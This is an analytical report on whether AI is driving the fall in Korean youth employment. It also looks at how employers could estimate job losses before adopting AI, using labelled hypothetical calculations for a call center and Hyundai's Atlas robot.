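Total employment in Korea is still growing, but youth employment has fallen since 2022, almost entirely in industries where AI can do much of the work. Korean economists broadly agree on this pattern but can't yet say how much of the decline AI caused. In July 2026, Korea had over 100,000 more workers than a year earlier but 191,000 fewer aged 15 to 29, according to Financial News' *Employment Rose by More Than 100,000* (2026).

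### Youth jobs in exposed industries

The main evidence comes from the Bank of Korea, the central bank. *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment* (Oh and Han, 2025) uses National Pension Service membership records to compare jobs by age group in industries with high and low AI exposure. Over three years, the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000, and 208,000 of those were in highly exposed industries. The number held by people in their fifties rose by 209,000, including 146,000 in highly exposed industries.

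Oh and Han call this "seniority-biased technological change". They argue that AI easily takes over routine work with clear rules, which companies tend to give to beginners, while it helps people whose work depends on experience or social skills. They found no clear effect on wages, perhaps because employers find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut pay.

The bank's August 2026 update covers June 2022 to June 2026. The loss had grown to 285,000 youth jobs, 94 percent of them in highly exposed industries, according to The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026). Youth employment fell by 31.4 percent in information services, 27.4 percent in publishing (which includes software), 16.6 percent in computer programming and 11.6 percent in professional services. Young people's share of new hires also fell, from an average of 36.9 percent between 2014 and 2019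 to 29.3 percent between 2024 and 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026).

Subtracting the first paper's figures from the second's suggests that young people lost another 74,000 jobs in the additional year, 60,000 of them in exposed industries. In other industries, the total loss rose from 3,000 to 17,000. The comparison is rough because the bank may have revised its data. If it is right, the decline has started to spread to work that AI does not do well, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

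The 94 percent figure matters only if exposed industries employed a much smaller share of young workers to begin with. *Transforming the Future*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund paper by Chang, Lee and colleagues, estimates that about half of Korean jobs are exposed to AI, with higher exposure among younger workers. The paper classifies exposure differently from the Bank of Korea, so its estimate is only a rough guide. But unless exposed industries employed far more than half of young workers, their share of the losses is much larger than it would be if losses were spread in proportion to employment.

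Pension records do not show whether an employer uses AI. The bank's comparison therefore shows which industries young people lost jobs in, but it cannot establish that AI was the cause. Anything else that reduced youth employment in those industries after 2022 would produce the same result.

Youth employment fell less in exposed industries where AI mainly assists people than in those where it can do the work by itself, which points more specifically to AI as a cause. A general slump in digital businesses does not obviously explain this difference. The finding is not proof, however, because the industries where AI assists people may have had steadier demand for other reasons.

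According to the update, young people with university degrees had an average unemployment rate of 8.2 percent between 2019 and 2022, against 8 percent for those with less education. After 2022 the rates were 7 and 5.4 percent. Unemployment fell in both groups, but the gap widened because it fell less among graduates. *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리* (Hong Ji-hee, 2026) gives a broader measure that also counts people with jobs who want more work. After November 2022 it averaged 9.4 percent for graduates and 8.5 percent for the others, whereas graduates had been slightly better off before then. Degrees have lost some of their advantage, as one would expect if AI were taking over graduates' entry-level tasks, but the pandemic also distorted the earlier period.

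### Causes other than AI

The Bank of Korea accepts that a shrinking youth population may have contributed significantly to the fall in youth employment. The number of people aged 19 to 34 fell from 12.88 million in 2000 to 10.4 million in 2024, and a smaller generation holds fewer jobs even if companies hire at the same rate. But the share of young people who have a job, which already accounts for population size, is also falling. Asia Business Daily's *Youth Job Market Tightens Further* (2026) put it at 43.6 percent, down 1.2 percentage points in a year, after 21 consecutive months of decline. A smaller population would also reduce youth employment in most industries, whereas these losses are heavily concentrated in a few.

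The effects of the pandemic are harder to separate from those of AI. Digital companies hired heavily when life moved online, and some of the later job losses were a return to normal staffing. This would have reduced employment in programming, publishing and information services, the same industries in which the bank found the largest losses.

Interest rates could have had a similar effect because many software companies depend on investors' money. The Bank of Korea raised its base rate from 0.5 percent in August 2021 to 3.5 percent in January 2023, and ChatGPT launched during that period, in November 2022. The bank began cutting rates in October 2024, yet the number of youth jobs kept falling into 2026. This makes interest rates less convincing as the main cause, although companies can be slow to respond to cheaper borrowing.

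The timing also shows that AI did not start the decline. July 2026 was the 45th consecutive month of year-on-year decline in youth employment, so the decline began in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Hardly any employer could have replaced people with it by then. *사업체의 AI 도입 현황 및 영향에 대한 탐색적 분석* (Kim Ki-min, 2026) found, from the Korea Labor Institute's panel of workplaces, that only 1.5 percent had adopted AI in 2022.

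More recent losses fit an AI explanation better. The Korea Times reported that the information and communications industry employed 74,517 fewer young people in July 2026 than a year earlier, its steepest fall since comparable records began in 2014. Together with professional, scientific and technical services, it accounted for just over half of all youth jobs lost that year. The pandemic hiring boom was by then at least four years old, so a correction should have largely finished.

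Korean employers had been becoming less willing to hire beginners for reasons other than AI. Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s* reports that a Bank of Korea study attributed 40 percent of the gap in regular employment between people in their twenties and thirties to companies' growing preference for experienced recruits. Remote work may have strengthened that preference, since beginners learn less from senior colleagues they rarely meet.

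A later retirement age might help explain why older workers gained jobs while younger ones lost them. The Korea Development Institute, a state research body, found that for each additional worker who benefited from an earlier extension of the retirement age, companies employed 0.58 more older people and 0.22 fewer young ones (Asia Business Daily, *KDI "One More Extension of Retirement Age Reduces Youth Employment by 0.2"*). However, that extension came several years before ChatGPT, so it cannot explain why the trend accelerated afterward.

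The economy's dependence on computer chips is another cause, because chip factories raise output and exports without hiring many people. In a report of 26 October 2026, the Bank of Korea estimated that young people's entry into regular jobs had shrunk by about 15 to 20 percent, Hong Ji-hee reported. Young people who would once have waited for a good job now take temporary, daily or part-time work. This makes the damage harder to see in employment figures, because these workers still count as employed.

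According to *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026), the October report attributes the faster decline to AI and calls for more flexible employment rules. Jung Sung-yeop, who leads the bank's work on employment trends, argued that strong job protection makes replacing staff expensive and puts too much of the burden on young people. Employers could cite this to support looser dismissal rules.

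Oh Sam-il, who led the research on exposed industries, said it was hard to call AI the main cause and described it as accelerating changes already under way. In September, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook went further, attributing youth unemployment to AI and companies' preference for experienced workers (Son, 2026, *PM says youth unemployment driven by AI*). Oh's description fits the timing better. AI has probably made the decline worse since about 2024, but the bank's figures do not show by how much.

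### Results by occupation

The evidence is more mixed across occupations. The Financial News editorial *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI* (2026) cites a National Assembly Budget Office analysis of young people in occupations highly exposed to AI. From November 2022 to the first half of 2025, their employment fell in accounting and bookkeeping, customer service and writing, but rose in computer work, finance and insurance, and human resources. The office found no clear evidence that AI was directly causing job losses. Asia Business Daily's *Is Generative AI Taking Away Professional Jobs from Young People?* reports that one of the office's analysts said even young professionals were experiencing AI more as help than as automation.

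This seems to contradict the Bank of Korea's figures for computer programming. But the bank counts workers by industry, so a programmer at an insurance company is counted under insurance. Its figures also cover a period that runs a year longer. Software firms could have cut junior staff while other companies hired more programmers, or the market for programmers could have weakened after mid-2025.

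*The impact of AI on the labour market*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 report on Korea, contains the most careful attempt to isolate AI's effect, covering 2018 to 2023. Bang Hyung-jun presented the same main estimates with further results in July 2026, so the two count as one study.

The researchers used employment insurance records and divided the workforce into 4,633 combinations of occupation and industry, such as accounting clerks in manufacturing. This helps because a slump in one industry affects all of its occupations, while a new technology affects the same occupation in every industry. They estimated an equation of this form:

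$$\Delta \ln E_{o,i} = \alpha + \beta_1 \text{AI}_o + \beta_2 \text{Robot}_o + \beta_3 \text{Software}_o + \beta_4 \text{Routine}_o + \gamma X_{o,i} + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the change in employment in occupation *o* and industry *i*. The coefficient β₁ measures how that change varies with the occupation's AI exposure after controlling for robots, ordinary software, how routine the work is, and other characteristics *X*, such as wages and workers' ages.

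For older kinds of AI, β₁ was −0.0057, meaning that an occupation ranked 10 percentile points higher in exposure had about 5.7 percentage points less growth in regular jobs over the five years. The standard error was 0.0030, so the estimate is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Without controls for software and robots, the estimate was slightly positive and not significant.

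The estimate for generative AI, which produces text or images, was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Employment of highly skilled workers, however, grew significantly faster in more exposed occupations. Wages also rose faster where exposure to generative AI was higher.

The researchers also ran the same comparison for 2015 to 2018, when generative AI could not have had any effect, and found that employment in the occupations it would later affect was already growing faster than elsewhere. Bang therefore warns that the method could show no effect, or even an increase, when generative AI was really reducing employment.

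Growth in more exposed occupations may have slowed, based on a rough comparison of the published estimates. With the same controls, 10 more percentile points of exposure was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more growth a year before 2018 and 1.1 points more a year afterward. However, the second estimate is not statistically significant, and the data end only a year after ChatGPT appeared, so most of any slowdown came before its release.

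An average can hide large differences between occupations, even among those that generative AI can assist. In Bang's figures, writers, translators and publishing specialists fell from 1.04 percent of the employees in these records in 2018 to 0.27 percent in 2023, while IT systems and web specialists, whom generative AI can also assist, rose from 1.27 to 2.06 percent.

The insurance records mostly cover regular employees, but about a quarter of Korean employees had temporary jobs in 2023. Employers can usually let temporary staff go more easily, so the study may miss some of the first people to lose work.

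### The survey behind the 71 percent

Four days before the KCTU's leaders met Lee, Korean media reported that AI had replaced some work at 71 percent of companies. *71% of Korean firms see AI replacing part of work* (Cho, 2026) reported that AI had replaced around 10 percent of tasks at these companies. The figures almost certainly come from a Korea Labor Institute survey that the OECD also used, since the percentages and wording match.

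The institute surveyed only companies with at least ten employees that already used AI, in manufacturing, information and communications, professional services and healthcare. Personnel managers and AI developers at 145 companies gave valid answers between October and December 2024. The headline figure of 71 percent therefore represents about 103 companies and does not describe Korean business as a whole.

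In the same survey, 95.5 percent of companies reported no change in the size of the department or team that had adopted AI. Among those whose tasks had changed, only 8.4 percent said AI had taken over every task in a job. Unions that cite the 71 percent as evidence of job losses are misreading it, but the 95.5 percent doesn't show that AI has had no effect on hiring either. The question was about existing teams after adoption, so a company that decided not to create a new position could truthfully report no change.

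Replacing tasks can still lead to fewer jobs. If AI does a tenth of the work of ten people, it saves about one person's working time. The employer can then produce more, reduce staff workloads, or not replace the next person who quits. One Korean company that handles intellectual property disputes told the Korea Labor Institute that AI could do about two tasks in ten and had not changed the size of its team. The company expected to need fewer people for the same work in five or six years.

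Oh told the National Assembly forum that workers have so far mostly kept the time that AI saves them. In *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?*, Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026) estimated these savings from household survey data and found them largest among less skilled workers and heavy users. Bizhankook reported that Oh added that employers do not fully see this spare time. He said that if that continues, they will end up hiring fewer people.

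### Fewer hires, few known dismissals

Most of the evidence suggests that Korean companies are recruiting less, which fits what employers do elsewhere. The OECD interviewed finance and manufacturing companies in eight countries in 2022. AI had reduced jobs in the most affected occupations at 23 percent of the companies, but most of these firms moved people to other work or waited for them to leave or retire. Many slowed hiring instead of cutting jobs, in case the AI did not work well.

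Korean companies that use AI also prioritize reassigning existing staff over recruiting, according to Edaily's *AI 도입한 '韓 기업' 10곳 중 3곳 불과* (2026). They are more interested in raising productivity than in restructuring. Chang Ji-yeon of the Korea Labor Institute adds that companies are recruiting less because they expect AI to improve. If so, young people could miss out on jobs that AI cannot yet do.

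Young workers are also leaving their jobs more often. The Bank of Korea counted 49,000 departures from industries highly exposed to AI over the past four years, up from 37,000 in 2016 to 2019. Some of these workers became unemployed, so not all left for better jobs. The count includes resignations and expired contracts as well as dismissals, and it does not show that employers are dismissing people because of AI.

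Surveys of workers and managers suggest that AI's effect on hiring is widespread, but they measure opinions. In a February 2026 poll of 1,000 office workers commissioned by the civic group Workplace Gapjil 119, about 52 percent said recruitment at their workplace had fallen since it introduced AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *52% of Office Workers Say "Hiring Decreased After AI Introduction"* (2026). Recruitment at those workplaces might have fallen even without AI.

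Employers' own answers are harder for opponents of regulation to dismiss. The Korea Enterprises Federation surveyed 395 companies with at least 100 employees in September and October 2026. *AI 쓰는 기업 96% "업무시간 줄었다"* (Kim Si-so, 2026) reports that 96 percent of those using AI said it had reduced working hours. Companies generally expected AI to reduce the hiring of young people and beginners, and about half of the large companies linked it to hiring fewer new staff.

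### How far AI has spread

Estimates of how many Korean companies use AI vary widely because they cover different firms and periods. Kim Ki-min found that adoption among workplaces in the Korea Labor Institute's panel rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to 5 percent by the end of 2023. It ranged from 3.5 percent of those with 30 to 99 employees to 16.9 percent of those with 500 or more. Another official survey, which the OECD cites, put adoption at 30.3 percent in 2023, and Edaily's report of August 2026 gives a similar figure of about three companies in ten. The last two figures come from different surveys, so adoption may have grown between them, but both suggest that most Korean companies have yet to adopt AI.

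Korean workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. Oh and Han cite a survey from May and June 2025 in which 63.5 percent of Korean workers used AI and 51.8 percent used it for work. Many were presumably using tools their company had never formally adopted. Employers can need fewer people as a result, even if they never made a purchase that could be assessed.

Robots have been in use longer than generative AI, and their effects on employment give the unions some reason to worry. In *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, Aum and Shin (2025) compared Korean regions with more and less exposure to newer digital technologies. They note that earlier waves of robots and computers mainly affected low-skilled men in manufacturing. The newer technologies instead hurt highly skilled workers and women, especially in services outside IT. In IT services, skilled employment fell but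 vacancies for skilled workers rose, which suggests that companies wanted different skills.

Bang still found a link between older forms of AI and slower growth in manufacturing jobs after accounting for robots. But one manufacturer interviewed by the Korea Labor Institute used AI mostly to warn workers about possible equipment failures, and said this rarely affected how many people it employed.

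None of this evidence covers humanoid robots such as Hyundai's Atlas. An ordinary industrial robot repeats a fixed movement, usually at a single station, while a humanoid might move between tasks that people still do. Past results could therefore understate humanoids' effect on jobs, or overstate it if the robots remain too expensive or unreliable for most factories.

### The United States and France

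Similar patterns have appeared abroad. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total employment.

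These results make purely Korean explanations less likely, because Korea's chip industry and retirement rules cannot account for what happened in the United States. American employers can dismiss people much more easily than Korean ones, so strict employment protection is not needed to produce the pattern, though it may make it worse in Korea.

The comparison does not rule out causes that all three countries share, including the end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates. *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand* (Chaloupka and Dias da Silva, 2026) examines a similar deterioration in youth employment across the euro area, where demand for workers was weakening generally.

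### What unions and their opponents can claim

The evidence does not yet support Yang's February warning of rapid job losses. Unions have a better case arguing that companies are hiring fewer entry-level workers for work that AI can do, and that AI is probably one of the reasons. This argument mostly concerns people who are not yet union members.

ITIF and the employers are right that total employment has grown and that AI has mostly changed jobs instead of eliminating them. But if employers had turned all of Oh's estimated 1 percent productivity gain into job cuts, Korea would have lost roughly 280,000 of its 28 million jobs over three years, or a little over 90,000 a year. Total employment has recently been growing by about 100,000 a year, and ordinary economic changes can easily move it by that much. A loss of this size could therefore go unnoticed in the national total, even though it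 would be very serious for the people affected.

The studies also cover a period before AI agents that can complete long tasks on their own became widely available. The OECD's employment data end in 2023, and its survey of companies dates from 2024. A compulsory assessment would apply to future purchases, and a company buying an agent in 2027 will learn little from the fact that a simpler program replaced a tenth of someone's tasks in 2024.

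In a survey published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, 43 percent of Korean companies said AI had raised their productivity, and they reported little effect on employment so far. But more than half expected AI to reduce employment over the next three years, according to Edaily's *AI로 생산성 높였다는 韓기업 43%* (2026). Managers may be wrong about what AI will be able to do, but they decide how many people to hire, so their expectations can affect jobs even if AI does less than they expected.

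Opponents can fairly reply that expected harm is a weak basis for a rule that would impose costs immediately. Oh and Han think the decline in youth jobs may not last, since a company that stops training beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff. Young people also use AI readily and could benefit from new kinds of work.

But economists need several years of data to separate AI's effect on employment from that of the business cycle. If Korea waits until the effect is beyond doubt, companies will already have made many of the purchases that an assessment was supposed to examine. Small effects so far are a good reason to reject emergency limits on AI, but a much weaker reason to reject a duty to study its effects.

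## Whether job effects can be estimated before adoption

An employer can usually work out in advance which tasks an AI system will take over and roughly how many hours of work it might save. The number of jobs lost is much harder to predict because it also depends on customer demand, how reliable the system turns out to be, and what the employer does with the saved time. An assessment could still help if it kept the estimates for tasks, hours and jobs separate, so that workers could see which figures management had measured and which it had guessed.

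### How an assessment would proceed

The KCTU is not known to have published a method for estimating job effects before adoption. The closest published model is the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023) from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, which designed it for systems that help manage people, such as software that allocates work or evaluates performance. To use it for a machine that takes over people's work, an employer would have to add an estimate of the effect on jobs.

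The employer begins by describing the system. In the British model, the employer asks the supplier a set of questions before buying, and records the answers and its own plans for using the system. IFOW acknowledges that this depends on how much suppliers are willing to disclose. The employer then judges whether the likely effects justify a full assessment.

For a full assessment, the employer would list the tasks in each affected job, measure how long they take and estimate how much of that time the system would save. The people who do the work can best check these figures, as the railway managers' miscalculation of a crew's hours showed.

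Management would then set out staffing scenarios. It might dismiss people, move them, leave posts empty when people quit, or keep everyone and produce more. The outcome is largely management's choice, so the employer's own plan may be the most informative part of an assessment. For example, a union would learn more from a board paper that budgets for 20 fewer posts than from an economist's forecast.

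Pay, workload, safety and surveillance need separate study because they are hard to infer from hours saved. In July 2026 Hyundai and its union were reviewing a fixed monthly salary for production workers as part of a pay overhaul prompted by AI (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*). If robots took over night shifts and overtime, workers who kept their jobs could still lose the allowances for those hours. Workload can rise even when a task gets much faster. In *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, Chang Ji-yeon reports that Korean artists can now design a character in one day instead of seven to ten. They spend more time fine-tuning the images, and learning and running the programs adds to their mental strain, though they say they are satisfied with their work. Chang also says that factory accidents have fallen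 noticeably since companies introduced AI safety systems, so an assessment should count benefits as well as harms.

IFOW wants employers to involve workers throughout and to give them technical audits they can understand and question. It does not specify how to choose a good auditor, which would be a problem for a company with no technical staff. In 2024 it published *GWAIA*, a guide for workplace representatives it had developed for Britain's Trades Union Congress, along with guidance on using the assessments in collective bargaining.

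The last steps are to plan remedies and check what happens after adoption. A remedy might be retraining, a slower introduction or a limit on the data the system collects. IFOW recommends a permanent workplace forum, with accountable managers and workers' representatives, to monitor the system and hear complaints.

### From exposed tasks to hours and jobs

The calculation starts with AI exposure. If task *i* takes up a share *w* of a job's working time, and AI could do a share *a* of that task, the job's exposure is:

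$$E = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

This is only technical potential. To estimate the hours saved, *S*, the assessor multiplies each task's potential by *u*, the share of it that the system achieves in practice, and subtracts *C*, the hours of new work it creates, such as checking its answers:

$$S = H\sum_i w_i a_i u_i - C$$

*H* is the total number of hours people work now. If demand for the work changes by a proportion *g*, and each person works *h* hours, the number of people the employer needs is:

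$$N = \frac{(1+g)(H-S)}{h}$$

The imaginary call center discussed earlier has 60 staff, and management expects an AI agent to do the work of 40. In this invented example, the staff each work 40 hours a week, for a combined 2,400 hours. Routine questions take 70 percent of that time, complaints 20 percent and record-keeping 10 percent. The agent could in principle answer all the routine questions and do half the record-keeping, so exposure is 75 percent, or 45 people's time.

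In practice, some callers insist on speaking to a person and the AI agent cannot complete some other calls, so it saves only 60 percent of the time spent on routine questions. It also achieves 80 percent of the possible saving on records. Together, these save 1,104 hours a week, but staff need 144 hours to check and correct the agent's work, leaving a net saving of 960 hours, or 24 people's time. If customers call 10 percent more often because they no longer have to wait, the center needs about 40 people, 20 fewer than before.

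If management cut 40 jobs anyway, the remaining 20 people would each have almost 80 hours of work a week. But if the agent saved 90 percent of the time on routine questions instead of 60 percent, the center would need only about 26 people, and management's plan would look much more reasonable. The outcome could depend on the time saving a supplier promises, so workers would want to see a trial on real calls.

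Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect depend on how researchers define exposure. Chang reports that generative AI could automate the work of 9.8 percent of employed Koreans and assist another 15.9 percent, whereas the International Monetary Fund's broader definition covers about half of Korean jobs. Workers would learn very little from an assessment that gave a percentage without defining exposure.

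Demand can offset a large saving in labor. The economist James Bessen found that American bank branches each needed about a third fewer tellers after cash machines arrived, but banks opened so many more branches that the total number of tellers held steady. Teller numbers fell later, as customers moved to online banking.

Hyundai's highly automated plant in the US state of Georgia was preparing this year to add a second shift and a second production line, Hansen reports in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (2026). The plant needs more people because it will build more cars. Hyundai's union fears that such plants will replace Korean ones. It pointed to a plan to raise the Georgia plant's annual capacity from under 100,000 vehicles to more than 500,000 by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*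 (2026). An assessment of the Georgia plant alone would show new jobs but miss any losses in Ulsan, which a company-wide assessment might show.

Redeployment can also let a company reduce the hours spent on a task without cutting jobs. Chang describes an electronics company that used AI to inspect components and reduced its inspection team from 20–30 people to two or three. The existing workers took on more skilled duties, such as managing the AI and analyzing data. An exposure score could have predicted that inspection would need fewer people, but only the company could say whether it would retrain the inspectors.

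Employers can also reduce staff by waiting for people to leave. If 15 percent of the call center's staff quit each year and nobody replaced them, it would shrink from 60 people to 40 in about two and a half years.

### A hypothetical assessment of Atlas

By widely quoted figures, Hyundai's Atlas robot costs about 14 million won a year to maintain, and a worker costs about 130 million won a year to employ. The difference of 116 million won appears to be the annual saving from replacing one worker. The union made a starker comparison in its January statement, which Asia Business Daily reported, between three workers earning 100 million won each and one robot that costs only maintenance after purchase. A robot might cover three shifts because, as HRD reported, analysts expect Atlas to operate for nearly 24 hours a day.

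Both comparisons leave out the purchase price, which is uncertain. Boston Dynamics told analysts that Atlas could initially sell for $130,000 to $140,000, according to The Star's *Rise of the robots pits Hyundai’s Atlas against Musk’s Optimus* (2026). Shin's *'100 Million' Possible Once Atlas Mass Production Begins in Earnest* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs estimates a starting price of about $120,000, falling to around $70,000 with mass production. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* gives an initial production cost of $140,000 (about 200 million won), falling to about 45 million won once production passes 50,000 units. That is twice as many robots as Hyundai plans to use itself, so the lowest figure depends on finding other buyers.

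If a robot costs 200 million won and lasts five years, the purchase price works out to 40 million won a year. Maintenance adds 14 million a year, and electricity, training data and supervision add another 16 million, for a total of 70 million. The lifespan and the 16 million are invented, because no reliable public figures exist for either.

The next unknown is how much work the robot does. BMW's logistics chief said the humanoids it is testing in South Carolina, which move components from containers into trolleys, are still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Another company, Figure AI, makes those robots, but their job closely resembles the first one planned for Atlas. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes a center Hyundai opened in Georgia in September, where Atlas practices factory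 tasks and engineers verify its performance before sending it to a production line. Hyundai may soon have good figures for Atlas's speed and reliability, but it is not known to have published any.

Three hypothetical cases show how much these figures matter. Each assumes that a worker on one shift costs 130 million won a year and the robot costs 70 million.

| Case | Speed relative to a person | Time in working order | Shifts a day | Workers' output replaced | Annual gain or loss per robot |
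|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 80% | 2 | 0.48 | 8 million won loss |
| Middle | 50% | 90% | 2 | 0.90 | 47 million won gain |
| Fast | 100% | 95% | 3 | 2.85 | 300 million won gain |

A hundred robots would therefore do the work of 48 to 285 people. The fast case, 285, is close to the union's assumption of three workers per robot, but it requires the robots to work around the clock. A robot that packs kits of parts might work ahead overnight, but one that fits parts to a moving car can work only when the line is running.

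Analysts' forecasts depend on similar assumptions. An analyst at Samsung Securities said Atlas could pay for itself within two years. With the costs assumed here, each robot would have to do about one full worker's job to achieve that. A Macquarie analyst put the operating cost at about $5.10 an hour if the price fell to $100,000. If that figure covers only the price, it implies nearly 20,000 hours of use, or about five years on two shifts. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost twice as much.

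The 130 million won may also be the wrong figure for the first jobs Atlas would replace. Hyundai plans to start with parts kits, which subcontractors' employees pack today, according to Park Sang-man. If such a worker cost Hyundai 60 million won a year, an invented figure, the middle case would change from a gain to a loss of 16 million won per robot. Hyundai might also find a cheaper machine. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". GM is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but do not walk. An assessment limited to humanoids would miss any jobs replaced by simpler machines.

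### How staffing decisions change the answer

Suppose Hyundai bought 100 robots at once for a group of 300 parts handlers it employed directly, and the middle case turned out to be right. The robots would do the work of 90 people and cost 7 billion won a year.

If the company dismissed 90 people immediately, it would save 11.7 billion won in labor costs and be 4.7 billion won better off each year, not counting severance pay. But Korean law makes such dismissals difficult for a profitable company.

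If the company waited for people to leave, and 15 retired or quit each year, it would need six years to reach the same staffing level. The robots would cost more than they saved until 54 people had left, in the fourth year. The company would do better to buy robots gradually as people left. A later retirement age would slow staff reductions further. In August, Hyundai and its union tentatively agreed on a possible extension of the retirement age to 65 if the law changes, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

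Redeployment could save money sooner if the company had 90 vacancies that the handlers could fill. The company wouldn't need to hire 90 new people, and all the existing staff would stay employed, but job seekers would lose those openings. If there were no vacancies and output didn't grow, the company would be paying for both the robots and the workers, so it would have little reason to buy the robots.

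An assessment that counted only dismissals would show 90 lost jobs under the first plan and none under the other two. A fuller assessment would need separate figures for current staff, contractors' workers and future openings. Companies can also create jobs at the same time. Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) reports that the August deal included hiring 500 technical workers for Hyundai's Korean production lines over two years. Management offered these jobs to ease fears about automation, so a forecast based on what Atlas can do would not have included them.

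### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of automation have often been poor guides to how many jobs would disappear, partly because readers mistook technical potential for a prediction. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later the United States had about 20 million more jobs. People widely quoted the 47 percent figure as a forecast of how many jobs employers would automate, which Frey and Osborne had not tried to estimate.

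Estimates of how many jobs could be automated depend heavily on the method. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers did, instead of treating everyone in an occupation as having the same job, and estimated that 9 percent of jobs across 21 OECD countries were automatable. Korea's share was 6 percent, the lowest in the group. This supports assessing particular workplaces, since people with the same job title often do different work.

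The early studies also misjudged which jobs were exposed. Frey and Osborne gave writers about a 4 percent chance of automation, and writing is now one of the tasks AI does most easily. Predictions about single occupations have also overstated the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

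These failures are a reason to distrust any single number, but they do not show that current fears are exaggerated. Today's systems can do far more than those of 2013, and a forecast can be wrong about timing but right about direction. The Macquarie analyst also said that Atlas could replace three to four million assembly workers worldwide when it is first adopted in 2028. Hyundai's factory will be able to make about 30,000 robots a year, so each robot made in the first year would have to replace at least 100 people. The estimate makes sense only as a measure of long-run potential.

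Official forecasts of total employment change quickly too. In 2025 the government expected the number of Koreans in work to grow by an average of 0.1 percent a year until 2033. A year later it expected almost no growth until 2034, with a decline from around 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jobs to Drop Sharply From 2030* (2026). The difference over a decade is roughly 200,000 jobs. In the new forecast, computer programming gains 55,000 jobs, partly because of AI, but an industry total gives little indication of the prospects for beginners, whose jobs in that industry have been disappearing.

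A company has an advantage over national forecasters because it controls its own hiring and knows its plans for the next year or two. But it also has an interest in the result, and a single workplace is small enough that one lost customer or canceled order can make the estimate wrong.

### Korea's experience with employment impact assessments

Korea has assessed the employment effects of public policies for about 16 years, but on a small scale. The government began with six projects in 2010, including support for regional industries and efforts to attract foreign investment, and planned 15 for 2011, according to the Korea Labor Institute's *고용영향평가제도의 개선방향* (2011). The government carried out 10 assessments in 2025 and selected 11 for 2026, of which five concern promising industries such as AI, two concern demographic change and four concern regional policy.

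Researchers at the Korea Labor Institute, other state institutes and universities do much of the work of estimating a policy's effects on employment and suggesting changes that might improve them. At the end of 2021, the labor ministry and the Korea Labor Institute (2021) presented results on the food industry, pet businesses, green industry and the promotion of an AI economy. The AI study came out less than a year before ChatGPT, so it forecast the effects of a technology that was about to change considerably.

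Yoon Yun-gyu welcomed the procedure's legal basis in 2010 as a response to economic growth that was producing too few jobs. Its purpose was to show officials how public policy could create more. Under the KCTU's proposal, an assessor studying an AI purchase would instead have to identify the people whose work might disappear, and would need confidential information from the employer.

There is no clear figure for how often ministries follow the recommendations. The labor ministry says it will send the 2025 results to the ministries and local governments concerned and monitor whether they act on them. A Korea Labor Institute report by Park, Lee and colleagues (2019) had already covered the use of assessments in policy, among other subjects. Nobody can say whether the system works without a record of which recommendations officials adopted and how the forecasts compared with later employment.

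Most of these assessments come late, and capacity would also be a problem. A state program that completes about 10 studies a year could not examine every company that buys an AI system. Under a general duty, employers would have to write most assessments themselves, while public researchers checked a sample or took on the largest cases.

### Systems that change after adoption

AI systems can gain abilities after an employer has assessed them. Hyundai plans to use the Atlas robot for parts kits in 2028 and for more complex assembly by 2030. Boston Dynamics uses AI to teach Atlas new tasks instead of programming every movement, so Hyundai might be able to move the same robot to different work without buying anything. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 10 percent of Hyundai and Kia's roughly 90,000 manufacturing workers arrange parts in order for the line, and about 40 percent work in final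 assembly. An accurate assessment of the first task could therefore miss the effects on a group of workers four times as large.

The obvious answer is to reassess periodically, and IFOW's model already includes monitoring throughout a system's life. A Korean rule could require a new estimate when a system is used for another task or saves many more hours than predicted, and a brief annual check otherwise. Employers would not need to start again after every software update. If only the success rate had changed, they could put the new rate into the same calculation.

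Hyundai's August agreement contains a looser version of this idea. Management promised to share with the union its progress on new businesses and technologies, and to work with employees on changes in manufacturing. Management could tell the union about Atlas's speed and reliability as results came in, though the promise is not known to require a written forecast.

Reviews would also show who forecasts well. If a supplier repeatedly promised savings that never appeared, or an employer predicted no job losses and then stopped hiring, workers and regulators could be more suspicious of its next estimates. The original assessment would have to include the staffing the employer expected without the new system. Without that baseline, management could blame weak sales for the same job losses that a union blamed on AI.

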